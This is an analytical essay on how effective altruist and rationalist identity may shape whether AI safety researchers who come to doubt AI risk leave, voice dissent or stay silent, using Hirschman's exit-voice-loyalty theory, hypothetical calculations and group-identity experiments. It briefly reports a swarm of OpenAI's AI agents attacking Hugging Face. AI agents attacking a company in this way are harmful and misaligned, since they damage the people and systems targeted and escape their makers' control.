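# Effective altruist and rationalist identity and the decision to leave AI safety work

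## The people, the communities and what leaving means

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Many of the people who do it belong to effective altruism or the rationalist community, two overlapping communities that took the danger seriously years before most computer scientists did. Occasionally, one of these people stops believing in the danger or stops believing that the job helps. Some then leave, while others stay, sometimes without telling anyone they have changed their minds. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether belonging to these communities is related to which choice people make, partly because "leaving" can mean several different things.

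### Two communities and a small field

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and look for causes where a given effort achieves a lot. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the movement began as a small community concerned largely with malaria bednets, deworming and kidney donation. It now directs tens of billions of dollars in grants, and AI is near the top of its concerns.

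The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a web forum about how to reason better. Its best-known figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group on the dangers of AI, about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers say that his essays and a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction he wrote helped bring them into the field. The Wikipedia article *Rationalist community* also lists the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches the community's reasoning techniques. It describes the community's borders as blurry and its overlap with effective altruism as large. Neither community has formal membership, so it is much harder to say when someone stopped being a rationalist than when they left a job.

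*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critical essay, states the belief about AI itself about as plainly as any source. The belief is roughly that computers will overtake people within a few decades at most, perhaps within three to five years, and that a machine that capable will achieve whatever goals it has. On this view, making those goals match human values is extremely difficult, and humanity will not survive if they don't match. Many people in AI safety hold a milder view.

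*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 technical and 500 non-technical, up from about 400 in 2022. The estimate is uncertain. A researcher from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected in the comments that it counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses many academics and Chinese groups. It listed 10 people at that centre, where the researcher would have counted 18. A commenter from another institute said it overcounted there, because only perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed work on the relevant risks. The people missing from the count probably also have the weakest ties to EA or LessWrong, so claims about the pull of community apply better to the people it includes.

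In that part the overlap is large. Coefficient Giving, the EA-linked funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on advanced AI. (Transformer, which reports the figure and complains about insularity, gets most of its own money from Coefficient.) A small circle of donors with EA ties also pays for much of the training of newcomers. Staff move between the organisations that give advice and money and those that do the research. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, has hired from Coefficient and from 80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation. EA's *Opportunities Board* lists AI safety positions. Much of this happens in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where a colleague is often also a friend, a partner or a housemate.

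However, these communities only partly overlap. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss found AI risk level with global health as the highest-ranked cause, with 35% of respondents calling AI a top priority, so a person can be an accepted member of the effective altruist community and care mainly about something else. People in AI safety also disagree with one another. In *aog's Shortform*, a series of short posts, aog sorts them into "scenes", including one around MIRI and LessWrong that wants to pause or stop AI development, and another around METR, Anthropic and the research group Redwood that works on practical techniques alongside the AI companies. Commenters disputed where aog drew the lines. aog also remarks that views on advanced AI look suspiciously correlated, as if many people had picked them up from their social networks and from popular writing. This is an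 impression with no data behind it, but if it is right, belonging to a community shapes people's beliefs well before they consider whether to stay or leave.

### An invented doubter

Ines, a hypothetical researcher, tests language models for dangerous abilities at a small non-profit in Berkeley. When she took the job, she put the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity at 20%. Four years later, she puts it at 1%, and she no longer thinks her tests would help much if she is wrong. A company that makes hospital software has offered her a job at similar pay. By her own judgment, that job would now do more good.

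Ines is a *doubter*, meaning someone in an AI safety role who has stopped believing, partly or wholly, in the claims about AI risk or the strategy that justify the role. The term applies whether or not she is right, and her 1% estimate may be badly wrong.

*Exit* means leaving, and each use of the word has to specify whether Ines is leaving the job, the field or the community. *Voice* means telling others in the group that she disagrees, in order to change what the group believes or does. Telling her sister over dinner would not count. *Silent staying* means keeping the job and never stating the disagreement.

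People can also voice disagreement first and leave later. In April 2024, Barnett explained in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a running thread he began in 2020, why he was more optimistic about AI than most other effective altruists and less willing to support heavy regulation. About a year later, he and two colleagues left the forecasting group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. It is unclear whether Barnett ever held the belief firmly enough to count as a doubter. Unlike Ines, who as far as she knows is the only doubter in her office, he also had like-minded colleagues. aog describes Epoch as a scene of its own, with its own thinkers and a shared optimism about making AI safe.

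*Identification* is how far a person counts membership of a group as part of who they are, which is separate from having friends in the group. Ines might identify strongly as an effective altruist but live in a town with no others, or she might share a home with five of them and feel no attachment to the label. *Loyalty*, as the economist Albert Hirschman used the word, is an attachment that makes a member stay when leaving would otherwise be the better choice. He expected it to make members speak up as well.

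### Belief, community, employer

Someone who works in AI safety can be loyal to the belief that AI is very dangerous, to the effective altruist or rationalist community, or to their employer. These loyalties usually occur together, so they are easy to mistake for one, but people do give up one and keep the others.

Leaving is easier when it only means changing employers. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy at the beginning of 2019 and left for the AI company Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes with great affection about Open Philanthropy and says he moved mainly because the new job might be the best way for him to help. His impression was that he worried substantially more than the typical person at Anthropic about AI that escapes its makers' intentions. So he kept that concern when he moved, and he already knew people at Anthropic.

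People can also drop the name and keep everything else. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Afterwards, some people who had happily called themselves effective altruists began calling themselves "EA adjacent" or avoided the subject.

*Dropping the label* here means ceasing to call oneself an effective altruist while continuing the same work. Commenters on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* give motives ranging from worry about future jobs to feeling let down by the movement's leaders. One of them, who campaigns with PauseAI, a group that wants AI development paused, had come to identify less with EA but still endorsed its principles when asked. Another pointed out that many people in Britain working in EA areas avoided the name even before 2020, so not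 using the label now doesn't always mean that someone has dropped it.

People can work at the same company whether or not they call themselves effective altruists. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* quotes the company's president, Daniela Amodei, telling Wired that she does not identify with the term, then lists the company's many ties to the movement, including her marriage to a co-founder of one of its main funders. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that they do identify as an effective altruist and know many colleagues who do. The post treats Amodei's answer as evasion, and perhaps it was, but she and the employee could both hold their jobs while describing themselves differently.

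A person can also belong to the community for years without sharing its concern about AI risk. *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* is by a woman who read about AI risk on LessWrong in 2011, disliked the idea of money going to it, and stayed devoted to global health. She changed her mind in 2017 because a friend and coworker was alarmed about it. The friend, a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit, felt like one of her own people, while the earlier advocates had seemed to be "California tech guys". She says group identity had been driving her view. A reader commented that being won over by a friend is not much better than being put off by strangers, and she agreed. This is one person's candid memory of her own motives, but it shows how community can lead someone toward a belief or away from it.

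The remaining combination, and the one closest to Ines, is someone who loses the belief, or never quite had it, and stays in the job. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, from 2026, is by someone at an organisation focused on AI safety who had put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 15%, mostly on gut feeling, and did not really believe in the extreme scenarios. That scepticism ended with the news that a swarm of OpenAI's own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The author recalls scoffing inwardly at the wilder scenarios but does not mention whether colleagues knew, so this may or may not have been a case of staying silently. Many people would also say that a 5 to 15% chance of catastrophe was already enough reason to do the job.

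### What the doubt is about

People become disillusioned with AI safety for quite different reasons. Some come to think the risk is lower than their colleagues believe. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is one such account, by a writer trained in mathematics and computer science who found that no argument for the risk stayed convincing when restated in different words. The writer suspected that a wish for "cosmic significance" had first made the cause attractive.

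Others think the danger is real but the response to it is mistaken. Judging by its title, the essay on "doomers" makes this complaint. In one passage, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* also rejects the advice that worried people should take jobs at AI companies, arguing that the company will change them before they change it. Carlsmith considers a related argument, that efforts to restrain AI development belong outside the companies, and is not persuaded.

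Some people distrust a particular organisation. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* raises the worry that a company which fudges small, checkable facts will be less honest when the stakes are higher. This charge has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, and someone who objects only to an employer's conduct is not a doubter in the sense defined above.

This section is mainly about people who, like Ines, have a lower estimate of the risk. A person who distrusts one organisation can apply to another. A person who thinks the strategy is wrong can join a campaign, or leave one for a lab, and will find some part of the community that agrees. Ines doesn't have these options, because her doubt counts against nearly every employer in the field and against the work her friends do. If attachment to a community holds people in jobs they no longer believe in, it ought to show up most clearly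 in cases like hers.

Ines's lower estimate does not by itself settle what she should do. A 1% risk is large when the stake is human extinction, and a colleague could accept her figure and still think the work worth doing. Her case tests loyalty only because she now thinks the hospital job is better.

### The question in a form that evidence could answer

Among people with equal doubts and outside options, do those who identify more strongly with the community stay in the job longer? Do they talk about their doubts more or less?

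Two versions of Ines could have the same 1% and the same offer from the hospital company. One sees being an effective altruist as part of who she is, while the other thinks of EA as some people who once paid for her training. If people like the first typically stay three more years and people like the second three more months, identification with EA is a good candidate for the cause.

The comparison needs the two "equals" because people who identify strongly differ from those who identify weakly in other ways. They may have fewer doubts, or they may have spent their whole careers at organisations that no outside employer has heard of. In the second case, they stay because nobody else is hiring them. Friends and housing also need to be separated from identity, since Ines could dread losing her room without caring at all about the name. Silence can have causes other than identity too. Carlsmith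 negotiated terms under which he clears writing about his work at Anthropic with the company and writes freely on other subjects. He still expected some friction, since informal pressure and busyness could also keep him from writing. Those pressures come from the employer, and someone with no attachment to EA would face them too.

People who lose faith in the cause may stop identifying with the community as a result. Researchers who survey both at the same time could therefore find weak identification among leavers and mistake it for a cause of their doubt. To avoid this, they would need to measure identification before the doubt began.

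Strong identification with EA could make someone with doubts more or less likely to leave. EA asks its members to go wherever they can do the most good, so a strongly identified Ines might resign sooner than a colleague who just likes the work. She might also stay and argue, or stay and say nothing because she fears what her friends would think or trusts their judgement over her own. If aog's hunch is right, the strongest effect may be on people who identify so closely with the group that they never develop doubts. A study restricted to doubters would miss them, so a finding of no difference would not show that the community has no influence on anyone.

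Nobody seems to have run this comparison on AI safety staff. Recruiting for such a study would be difficult because the field has roughly a thousand people, and the doubters who matter most have told no one about their doubts.

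## Hirschman's theory of loyalty applied to a doubter

The best-known theory of why people stay in organisations does not easily explain doubters who have told no one. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, attached members put off leaving and use the extra time to press for improvement. If so, a close-knit community should hear more from its doubters than a loose one. The argument works well for the dissatisfied customers and party members he mainly had in mind. It would need substantial changes to apply to Ines, because she has stopped believing in the danger from AI, while her employer is no worse than when she joined.

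### Decline, exit and voice

Hirschman assumes that every organisation sometimes falters, as when a carmaker sells an unsafe model or a public school gets worse, and that people can often fix the problem if they learn of it in time. Customers may alert managers through exit, which shows up as falling sales. They may also use voice, which for Hirschman includes any attempt to change a bad state of affairs instead of escaping from it, whether by complaining, campaigning or organising.

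Hirschman thought economists noticed only exit and political scientists only voice. He criticized Milton Friedman, who wanted to give parents vouchers so they could express their views about schools by moving their children, and who disparaged the "cumbrous political channels" they otherwise had to use. Hirschman replied that the direct way to express a view is to state it, and suggested that training in economics made this harder to see.

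Exit and voice both have weaknesses as signals. If every customer left after one bad month, the firm would fail before anyone could fix anything, so Hirschman wants a mix of alert customers who leave and sluggish ones who keep paying in the meantime. Voice suffers because the people who would be best at it are often the first to go. Parents who care most about schooling move their children to private schools early, and the public school loses its most effective critics. Its officials may even welcome the lack of complaints. Hirschman thought of the relation as roughly hydraulic, in that leaving releases pressure that would otherwise drive complaint.

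Something similar could easily happen at Ines's non-profit. Suppose three people there came to doubt the tests, and the one with the firmest opinions and the best outside offer resigned within a month. The other two would be less sure of themselves and would have lost their most likely ally. The director would have little idea why the person had left. People leave jobs for money, for a partner in another city or out of boredom, and someone resigning to work on hospital software might not mention a 1% estimate in the letter.

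Hirschman later accepted that departures can also provoke complaint. In a 1990s essay on the end of East Germany, he described how people fleeing to the West in 1989 helped prompt others to protest at home. A resignation in AI safety could have that effect only if colleagues knew the reason for it, so a quiet move to a hospital company could not. An open break, like Barnett's disagreement with other effective altruists before he co-founded Mechanize, could perhaps embolden someone who privately agreed.

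### What loyalty adds

In Hirschman's theory, loyalty keeps good critics in an organisation for longer. He writes that it "holds exit at bay and activates voice". He imagines a member who disagrees with an organisation more and more. When she reaches the point at which she would have left if she felt no attachment, she stays to argue. As her disagreement grows further, she threatens to leave, and eventually she does.

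Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful where it seems least rational. If two clubs are nearly identical, a small decline in one could drive its members to the other before anyone had time to fix the problem, so it helps if some members are irrationally fond of their club. Loyalty is unnecessary when the nearest alternative is much worse, because people will stay anyway.

The threat of leaving gives a critic some leverage, but only a member who is able to leave can make it. A member with no attachment would already have left without bothering to threaten, so loyalty helps, but only while it has a limit. A director who knows that Ines will never resign can listen politely and change nothing. A member who stays and says nothing loses the leverage altogether, because nobody knows they might leave.

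Hirschman expected people who had a hard or expensive entry to start complaining later, because they have a motive not to notice that the place is deteriorating. Once they did notice, he expected them to complain harder than others, because they want their sacrifice to have been worth it. He and two psychologists designed an experiment on this, which he described in an appendix to the book. Had Ines abandoned a doctorate and moved across the world to work on AI safety, she might have taken eight years to reach 1% instead of four, and then complained much more loudly. Some people who sacrificed a lot to enter might never reach 1%.

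Hirschman distinguished loyalty from penalties for leaving. A gang that beats deserters has low turnover, but it would be odd to call that loyalty. Heavy penalties also discourage members from threatening to leave, because they may expect punishment for merely talking about it. People who quit AI safety jobs don't face violence, but if Ines expects her housemates to become distant when she resigns, she may also expect this when she says she is thinking of resigning. In that case, her friendships discourage her from leaving without encouraging her to speak up.

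Hirschman's last complication is that some members can't escape an organisation's effects by leaving it. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people who went to public schools. If the move makes the public school worse, it may be a mistake even on purely selfish grounds. Hirschman saw that this reasoning can trap people, because someone who stays to prevent the worst feels more needed as things get worse, and so never seems to have reason enough to leave. His examples include American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues gave them a recognised role as dissenters, knew in advance what they would say, and discounted it.

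Human extinction is about as inescapable as an effect can be. A researcher who thinks the danger is real but her employer's strategy is poor would be no safer if she left to work on hospital software, and if she thinks the strategy would get worse without her, she has a serious reason to stay. Ines, who doubts the danger itself, has much less reason to. On this part of the theory, then, people who doubt the strategy should be more likely to stay than people who doubt the danger. Staying for this reason isn't loyalty in the strict sense, because if staying really does more good, no attachment is needed to explain the choice.

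### How long loyalty delays a resignation

Hirschman gave no formula for the delay, but an invented case makes it exact. Let Ines score jobs by how much good she thinks she does in them. Her AI safety work starts at 100 and falls by 10 a year as her doubts grow, while the hospital job is worth 70 throughout. With no attachment, she leaves when the two are equal:

100 − 10*t* = 70, so *t* = 3 years.

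Now suppose that belonging is worth 20 to her on the same scale, and that she would lose it by leaving the job:

100 + 20 − 10*t* = 70, so *t* = 5 years.

Loyalty has kept her for two extra years. The delay is the value of loyalty divided by the yearly fall in the work's value, so the same attachment holds people longer when they lose their belief slowly. If the work's value fell by only 5 a year, 20 points of loyalty would hold her for four extra years. If she read one devastating argument and the value dropped overnight from 100 to 40, the same 20 points wouldn't keep her at all, since 60 is still less than 70. A mild attachment can hold people for years if they drift away from a belief, and these people may also find it hardest to say what has changed.

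Waiting from year 3 to year 5 loses her 20 points in total, because the gap between the two jobs grows from nothing to 20 points a year, an average of 10 over two years. That is about what she would achieve in three and a half months at the hospital company. For Hirschman, the two years also give her a chance to repair the work. If speaking up brought it back to 100 for the five years after that, it would beat the hospital job by 30 points a year, or 150 in total. Ignoring any downside to speaking up, a 13% chance of success would be enough to justify the wait. If she says nothing, the chance is much smaller and she still loses the 20 points.

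The calculations also assume that belonging stays worth 20 as belief declines, which may be wrong. Much of the pleasure of belonging to a community built around a concern comes from sharing that concern. If the attachment started at 20 and lost 5 points a year as belief declined, Ines would leave after three years and four months, only four months later than someone with no attachment. When people like her leave therefore depends a great deal on whether they are attached to friends, who may stay friends, or to being one of the few who see the danger.

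The date of a resignation also doesn't identify its cause. Ines might feel no attachment to effective altruism but stand to lose a cheap room and some useful contacts, together worth 20 points, if she left. The hospital job would then be worth only 50 to her, and she would leave when 100 − 10*t* = 50, which is again year 5. An outsider with a complete record of when people quit could not tell her from the loyal Ines. The extra two years could come from identification, embeddedness or high rents in Berkeley.

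### Why more doubters need not mean more dissent

If loyalty keeps doubters in their jobs longer, there will be more of them inside the organization at any time. Hirschman's conclusion that loyalty produces more complaint then follows if doubters keep speaking up at the same rate, which is a large assumption.

Two invented communities, one loose and one close, each gain 10 new doubters a year. In the loose one, 30% of the doubters leave their jobs each year, so their number settles at about 33, where roughly 10 leave as 10 arrive. In the close one, only 15% leave each year, so the number settles at about 67. In the loose community, 40% of the doubters tell colleagues that they disagree, compared with only 15% in the close one, where people have more friendships to lose.

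| | Loose community | Close community |
|---|---|---|
| New doubters each year | 10 | 10 |
| Share of doubters who leave the job each year | 30% | 15% |
| Doubters inside, once the number settles | about 33 | about 67 |
| Share who speak | 40% | 15% |
| Speakers | about 13 | about 10 |
| Silent stayers | about 20 | about 57 |
| Departures each year | 10 | 10 |

The close community has twice as many doubters, but fewer people there voice doubt, so a newcomer who judged opinion by listening would conclude that doubt was rarer there. Counting resignations wouldn't reveal the difference either, because once the numbers settle, as many people must leave each year as arrive, which is 10 in both places. The effect of loyalty can be seen only in how long doubters stayed before leaving.

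These percentages are hypothetical, but they help find the point where the answer changes. The close community has twice as many doubters, so it will have more speakers if its doubters speak up at more than half the loose community's rate, which here means above 20%. If they spoke up at the same 40% rate, the close community would have about 27 speakers, and Hirschman would be right by a wide margin.

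The 20% threshold is the rate at which doubters would speak if loyalty only added people who stay silent. The 33 doubters who would have been there anyway speak as before, which gives 13 speakers, and the 33 extra ones stay for their friends and say nothing. The overall rate is then 13 out of 67, or 20%, and both communities have the same number of speakers. Loyalty reduces that number only if it also silences some people who would otherwise have spoken. Experiments on group identification bear directly on whether attachment has this effect on individuals.

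In a young field that starts with no doubters, the loose community would have about 28 after five years and the close one about 37, because long stays wouldn't have had time to accumulate. At the same speaking rates, 11 doubters would speak in the loose community and fewer than 6 in the close one. AI safety has grown quickly since 2022, so its number of doubters may well be closer to these early figures than to the settled ones in the table.

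The number of people who speak up doesn't determine how much they accomplish, so ten speakers could accomplish more than 13. A long-serving colleague who plainly wishes the group well may get a better hearing than someone about to leave, which is part of what Hirschman liked about loyalty. But colleagues may also learn to discount a known doubter, as the officials who supported the Vietnam War did with their dissenters.

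### When the member has stopped believing

Hirschman's dissatisfied customer wants a safe car, and the carmaker has, or ought to have, an interest in selling one. They disagree about how well the carmaker is meeting that goal. If the customer complains and the firm responds, both are better off, so Hirschman can treat voice as a means of recovery.

Ines's opinion of what the tests are for has fallen from 100 to 70, though her non-profit may be running better tests than ever. If she persuaded all her colleagues, they would have no reason to keep testing models for dangers they no longer believed in. An honest board might then return its grants and close the non-profit, which would put her friends out of work. They therefore have a reason to resist her that is unrelated to the evidence, and she has a reason to keep quiet that looks more like kindness than cowardice.

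The theory is a little broader than this suggests. Hirschman also wrote about political parties, whose members can disagree about direction as well as competence. When a party moves to the centre, its radicals see a decline and its moderates see an improvement. But even the angriest radical usually wants the party to exist and win elections, whereas Ines's disagreement is more fundamental.

It matters a lot which group she is trying to change. Ines still shares effective altruism's aim of doing as much good as possible. If she argues that the movement should spend less on AI and more on malaria, she is acting as Hirschman's loyal member does, by telling an organisation that it is falling short of its own purpose. The rationalist community professes to care about having true beliefs, so a well-argued case for 1% ought to count as a contribution there. Only the non-profit and the field of AI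 safety would have to do less of what they exist to do if her voice succeeded. An effective altruist in global health could therefore see her argument as repairing the movement, while a colleague at the non-profit could see it as a threat.

Doubt about strategy fits the theory at every level. A colleague who thinks the danger is real but the tests are badly designed wants better tests, and she can win that argument without anyone losing a job.

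Hirschman had little reason to consider another kind of recovery, in which the person complaining turns out to be wrong. That rarely happens when a customer complains about a car, but Ines might be wrong about the work. If she tells her colleagues why she is at 1%, one of them may show her that she has made a mistake, and her estimate of the work will rise again although the work hasn't changed. Speaking up could then return her to 100 whether she wins the argument or loses it. Staying silent is therefore more wasteful than in the ordinary case, because she would keep her doubt even if it was wrong.

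The delay is also harder to judge. Hirschman could call it useful because he started from a real decline that somebody ought to repair. If Ines is right about AI, her two extra years are mostly a loss, and a smaller field would be a good outcome. If she is wrong, the field benefits from keeping an experienced tester, provided she still tests carefully, and a persuasive campaign by her could do serious harm. More voice from doubters gives a group more information, but it doesn't necessarily benefit the world.

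### Does anyone have to listen?

Political scientists who turned Hirschman's argument into mathematics made voice depend on bargaining power. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats leaving as a costly decision that an organisation's leaders can prevent by choosing a suitable policy. Voice also has a cost, but it gives members a part in setting the policy and a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves.

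Suppose it would cost the non-profit 30 to replace Ines and 10 to redesign a test that she thinks is pointless. Redesigning the test to keep her would save 20, which the two sides could divide, so she can bargain. But if she wants the director to stop assuming that AI is dangerous, agreeing would mean giving up the whole organisation, and no saving on recruitment could make up for that. The director would be better off hiring someone who believes AI is dangerous. On this reasoning, doubters can bargain for a change of method, but they can change the organisation's premise only by persuading the director.

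*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reflection on the book fifty years after it appeared, objects that the most prominent of these models now make exit the source of all influence, so that people who can't leave have no power even when they speak. The models also tend to assume that people are fighting over a fixed amount, and they leave aside how people come to act together. The article argues that people who can't leave have a stronger reason to organise, and that groups few people leave build up the ties that make organising possible. Influence should then be high when leaving is very easy, because threats to leave work, and high again when leaving is very hard, because people organise. It should be lower when leaving is only moderately hard.

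Ines is in between. She can leave, so she has no need to start a movement, but leaving would hurt enough to make her hesitate. Joining with others is also harder for her than for citizens whose government has raised the price of water, who can all see the new price and guess that their neighbours are furious. A doubter has no such signal. Each of the 57 silent stayers in the close community could believe that she is the only doubter, and as long as they all believe this, none of them will hear another speak up. One public event that changed many minds at once might end the silence, because each doubter could then guess that colleagues had reacted in the same way. Dense friendships could also help if people trusted a few friends with their doubts, but would keep people quiet if they mainly feared losing those friends.

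### Barry's objection

The political philosopher Brian Barry examined the logic of Hirschman's book in detail in his *Review Article* (1974) and made two complaints that still matter. The first was that loyalty is an "ad hoc equation-filler", because one can explain whatever a member does by calling her loyalty weak if she leaves early and strong if she stays.

The delay calculation is vulnerable to this objection. If Ines left after four years, it gives a loyalty of 10, and if she left after nine, it gives 60. Because we can work out her loyalty only from when she left, it can't explain when she left. The remedy is to measure identification before the doubt begins, which the comparison between two versions of Ines needs anyway. With that measurement, the model makes a prediction that could turn out to be false, namely that a person who scored high at the start will leave later than one who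 scored low.

Barry also pointed out that Hirschman had treated two separate decisions as one: whether to leave and whether to speak. Ines can stay and argue, or resign without explanation, which are Hirschman's main cases. She can also resign and publish her reasons, or keep the job and say nothing. This last option, silent staying, has no obvious place in a theory that offers a choice between exit and voice. Hirschman did mention loyal members who suffer in silence because they trust that things will improve, but a theory of doubters has to give them more attention than he did.

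Birch, replying in *Economic Models in Political Science* (1975), called the review valuable and continued the argument. In *Exit, voice and loyalty*, Dowding, John and colleagues (2000) examined how researchers in several fields had used Hirschman's ideas. They admired the original insight but found the results "somewhat disappointing". They argued that the scheme is more complex than it looks, and that researchers need to distinguish between kinds of exit, kinds of voice and grounds for loyalty before they can state a hypothesis that evidence could contradict.

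Dowding and John, in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, distinguish three ways to exit a public service: moving to another area, switching to a private provider and switching between public ones. They also separate voice into complaining about one's own service, voting and collective action. They drew seven hypotheses from this framework and tested them in an online survey about local services in Britain. Their later book uses a five-year panel study of British citizens and treats loyalty as a form of social investment. Simmons, in *Book Review*, calls the book the first thorough empirical study of Hirschman's ideas.

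Dissatisfaction with a clinic is quite different from dissatisfaction with a belief, but researchers studying doubters can still divide exit and voice into narrower categories and follow the same individuals over time. Ines might leave her job, the field or the community, and she would lose something different in each case. She might complain to her director about one test, post her whole case on a forum, or find other doubters and act with them. Friendships could easily encourage the private complaint and discourage the public post. Researchers who asked only whether she had "spoken up" would average these two effects and might conclude that friendships make no difference.

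### Loyalty as waiting

Psychologists added a fourth response, neglect, to account for the silent members missing from Hirschman's theory. Rusbult, Zembrodt and Gunn proposed it in 1982 for people unhappy in romantic relationships, and Farrell applied it to unhappy employees the following year. Their model classifies responses as active or passive, and as constructive or destructive to the relationship. Voice is active and constructive, while exit is active and destructive. Neglect is passive and destructive, because the person stays but lets the relationship deteriorate. Loyalty is passive and constructive, and means waiting in the hope that matters will improve.

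Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean an attachment that, among other effects, leads people to speak up. The later model uses the word for a behavior, waiting patiently without speaking up. If a researcher reported that loyal employees rarely raise problems, her finding would contradict Hirschman if she had measured attachment, but would only repeat her definition if she had measured patient waiting. Studies of workplace loyalty use both meanings, so interpreting their findings requires checking what the questionnaire measured.

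The fourth category is still useful because people who stay and say nothing can be doing quite different things. One version of Ines works as carefully as before and waits to see whether the next generation of models changes her mind. Another has stopped checking her test results closely because she doesn't think they matter. The two look the same from outside, at least for a while, but a field that relies on those results should worry much more about the second. A third does excellent work for the salary and expects nothing to change, and she doesn't fit either category well.

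A doubter who waits passively may find that their belief comes back. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes scepticism that ended with news of a single attack, without anyone having to argue the point at a staff meeting. For someone who expects similar evidence within a year or two, keeping the job and saying little is a reasonable gamble, and it needn't involve any attachment to the community.

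*All powerful voice?*, a paper on employee voice, argues that research on the effects of workplace voice schemes should routinely include exit, loyalty and neglect, and that power underlies all four. This is good advice for anyone trying to interpret the level of open disagreement in an AI safety organisation. A quiet staff meeting might mean that everyone agrees, that the people who disagreed have left, or that those who remain are keeping quiet because they depend on the same few funders. An anonymous channel for criticism would help only in the last case.

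## Laboratory experiments on staying and dissenting

In experiments, people who identify strongly with a group are slower than others to leave it for something better, and readier to criticise it in public if they believe it is harming itself. Both findings fit Hirschman's prediction that attached members stay and speak up, but most of the participants were students with little to lose, and the experiments did not study people who had stopped believing in a group's purpose. Whether the findings apply to Ines depends largely on how she sees her doubt. Attachment should push her to speak up if she thinks her colleagues' estimate of the danger is damaging the group, but the experiments give much less reason to expect this if she merely thinks they are wrong.

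Most of this research starts from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. The theory holds that people get part of their sense of who they are from the groups they belong to, such as a nation, a profession or a football club. They want those groups to look good, and they feel a club's defeat as partly their own. *Social identity theory*, a short overview, separates the strength of an identity, which this report has so far called identification, from its content, which is what the group stands for and expects of its members, as in "real men don't cry". A devoted effective altruist and a devoted Marine could score equally high on identification but have learned different lessons about arguing with the person in charge.

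### Leaving a group that has failed

Van Vugt and Hart (2004), in *Social identity as social glue*, tested whether identification keeps people in a group when they could do better elsewhere. They put students in groups of six with a shared fund that needed four contributors to succeed. They then told the students, falsely, that their group had failed, and offered them a chance to leave. The offer was attractive for some students and unattractive for others, and all rated how much they wanted to stay.

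In the first experiment, when the exit was attractive, people who identified strongly with their group wanted to stay more than those who identified weakly. Van Vugt and Hart found no reliable difference when the exit was unattractive. Hirschman would have expected this, since people don't need loyalty to refuse an unattractive exit.

If AI safety works the same way, identification should matter most for people who, like Ines, have a good offer elsewhere. A survey that mixed them with colleagues who had no other prospects would make identification look less important than it is for them.

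The game differs from Ines's situation in who bears the loss. A student who turned down the attractive offer gave up a personal benefit to stay with people who needed contributors. When Ines turns down the hospital job, her colleagues keep a tester, but she thinks the world is worse off. The students also could not argue with their group about how to run the fund, so the experiments measure willingness to leave but not voice.

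### Why the high identifiers stayed

Van Vugt and Hart used the second and third experiments to compare three explanations for why high identifiers stay. They might want to justify what they have already put into the group, they might believe that decent members don't abandon a group in trouble, or they might view their membership more positively, even after hearing that the group failed. The results fitted the third explanation best.

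These explanations would mean different things for Ines. If past investment were the reason, she would stay to avoid admitting that four years had been a mistake, and an equally devoted newcomer would leave without much trouble. If she felt bound not to abandon the group, she would know the hospital job was better and feel like a deserter for wanting it. A kind word from her director might then release her. If she had a rosier view of the group, she might feel no conflict, because the hospital job wouldn't look better to her.

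The last possibility changes the earlier calculation of how long loyalty delays a resignation. That calculation added 20 points for belonging to an honest estimate of the work, but a rosy view would distort the estimate itself. Suppose a detached Ines would see the value of her work fall from 100 by 10 points a year, while an Ines who thinks warmly of the group sees it fall by only 6. The hospital job is still worth 70:

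100 − 6*t* = 70, so *t* = 5 years.

The rosy Ines resigns in the same year as the loyal Ines. But the loyal Ines knew from year 3 that the hospital job would do more good, and for two years she could have argued, or a curious colleague could have got her to voice her doubt. The rosy Ines had much less to say. A researcher who measured delay from the moment each preferred the hospital job would record two years for the loyal Ines and zero for the rosy Ines, although attachment delayed both equally.

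However, thinking well of a group that has just failed at a game is very different from misjudging the chance of human extinction. *Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance* (Gutworth, 2013) provides slightly closer evidence from a survey of 147 college students with jobs. The more attached they were to their employer, the less they thought its norms fell short of better standards, with a correlation of −0.44, which is fairly strong for a questionnaire. Attachment may make people overlook bad norms, but people may also lose their attachment to employers whose norms are bad, and a single survey can't separate the two.

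### Dissent and disengagement

For a long time, researchers usually found that people who identify strongly with a group follow its norms more closely than those who identify weakly. In 2008, the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed an exception, the normative conflict model. A norm here is roughly what most members do or think. In an AI safety office, it might be treating a 20% chance of catastrophe as a sensible figure. Normative conflict arises when a member compares the norm with another standard, moral or practical, and decides the norm falls short.

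Packer thought that what a member does next depends on how strongly they identify with the group. Strong identifiers tend to *dissent*, departing from the norm to change it and improve the group. Weak identifiers tend to *disengage*, by neglecting what they owe the group, distancing themselves from it or leaving. Dissent is close to what Hirschman called voice, while disengagement covers both exit and neglect, a category that later psychologists added.

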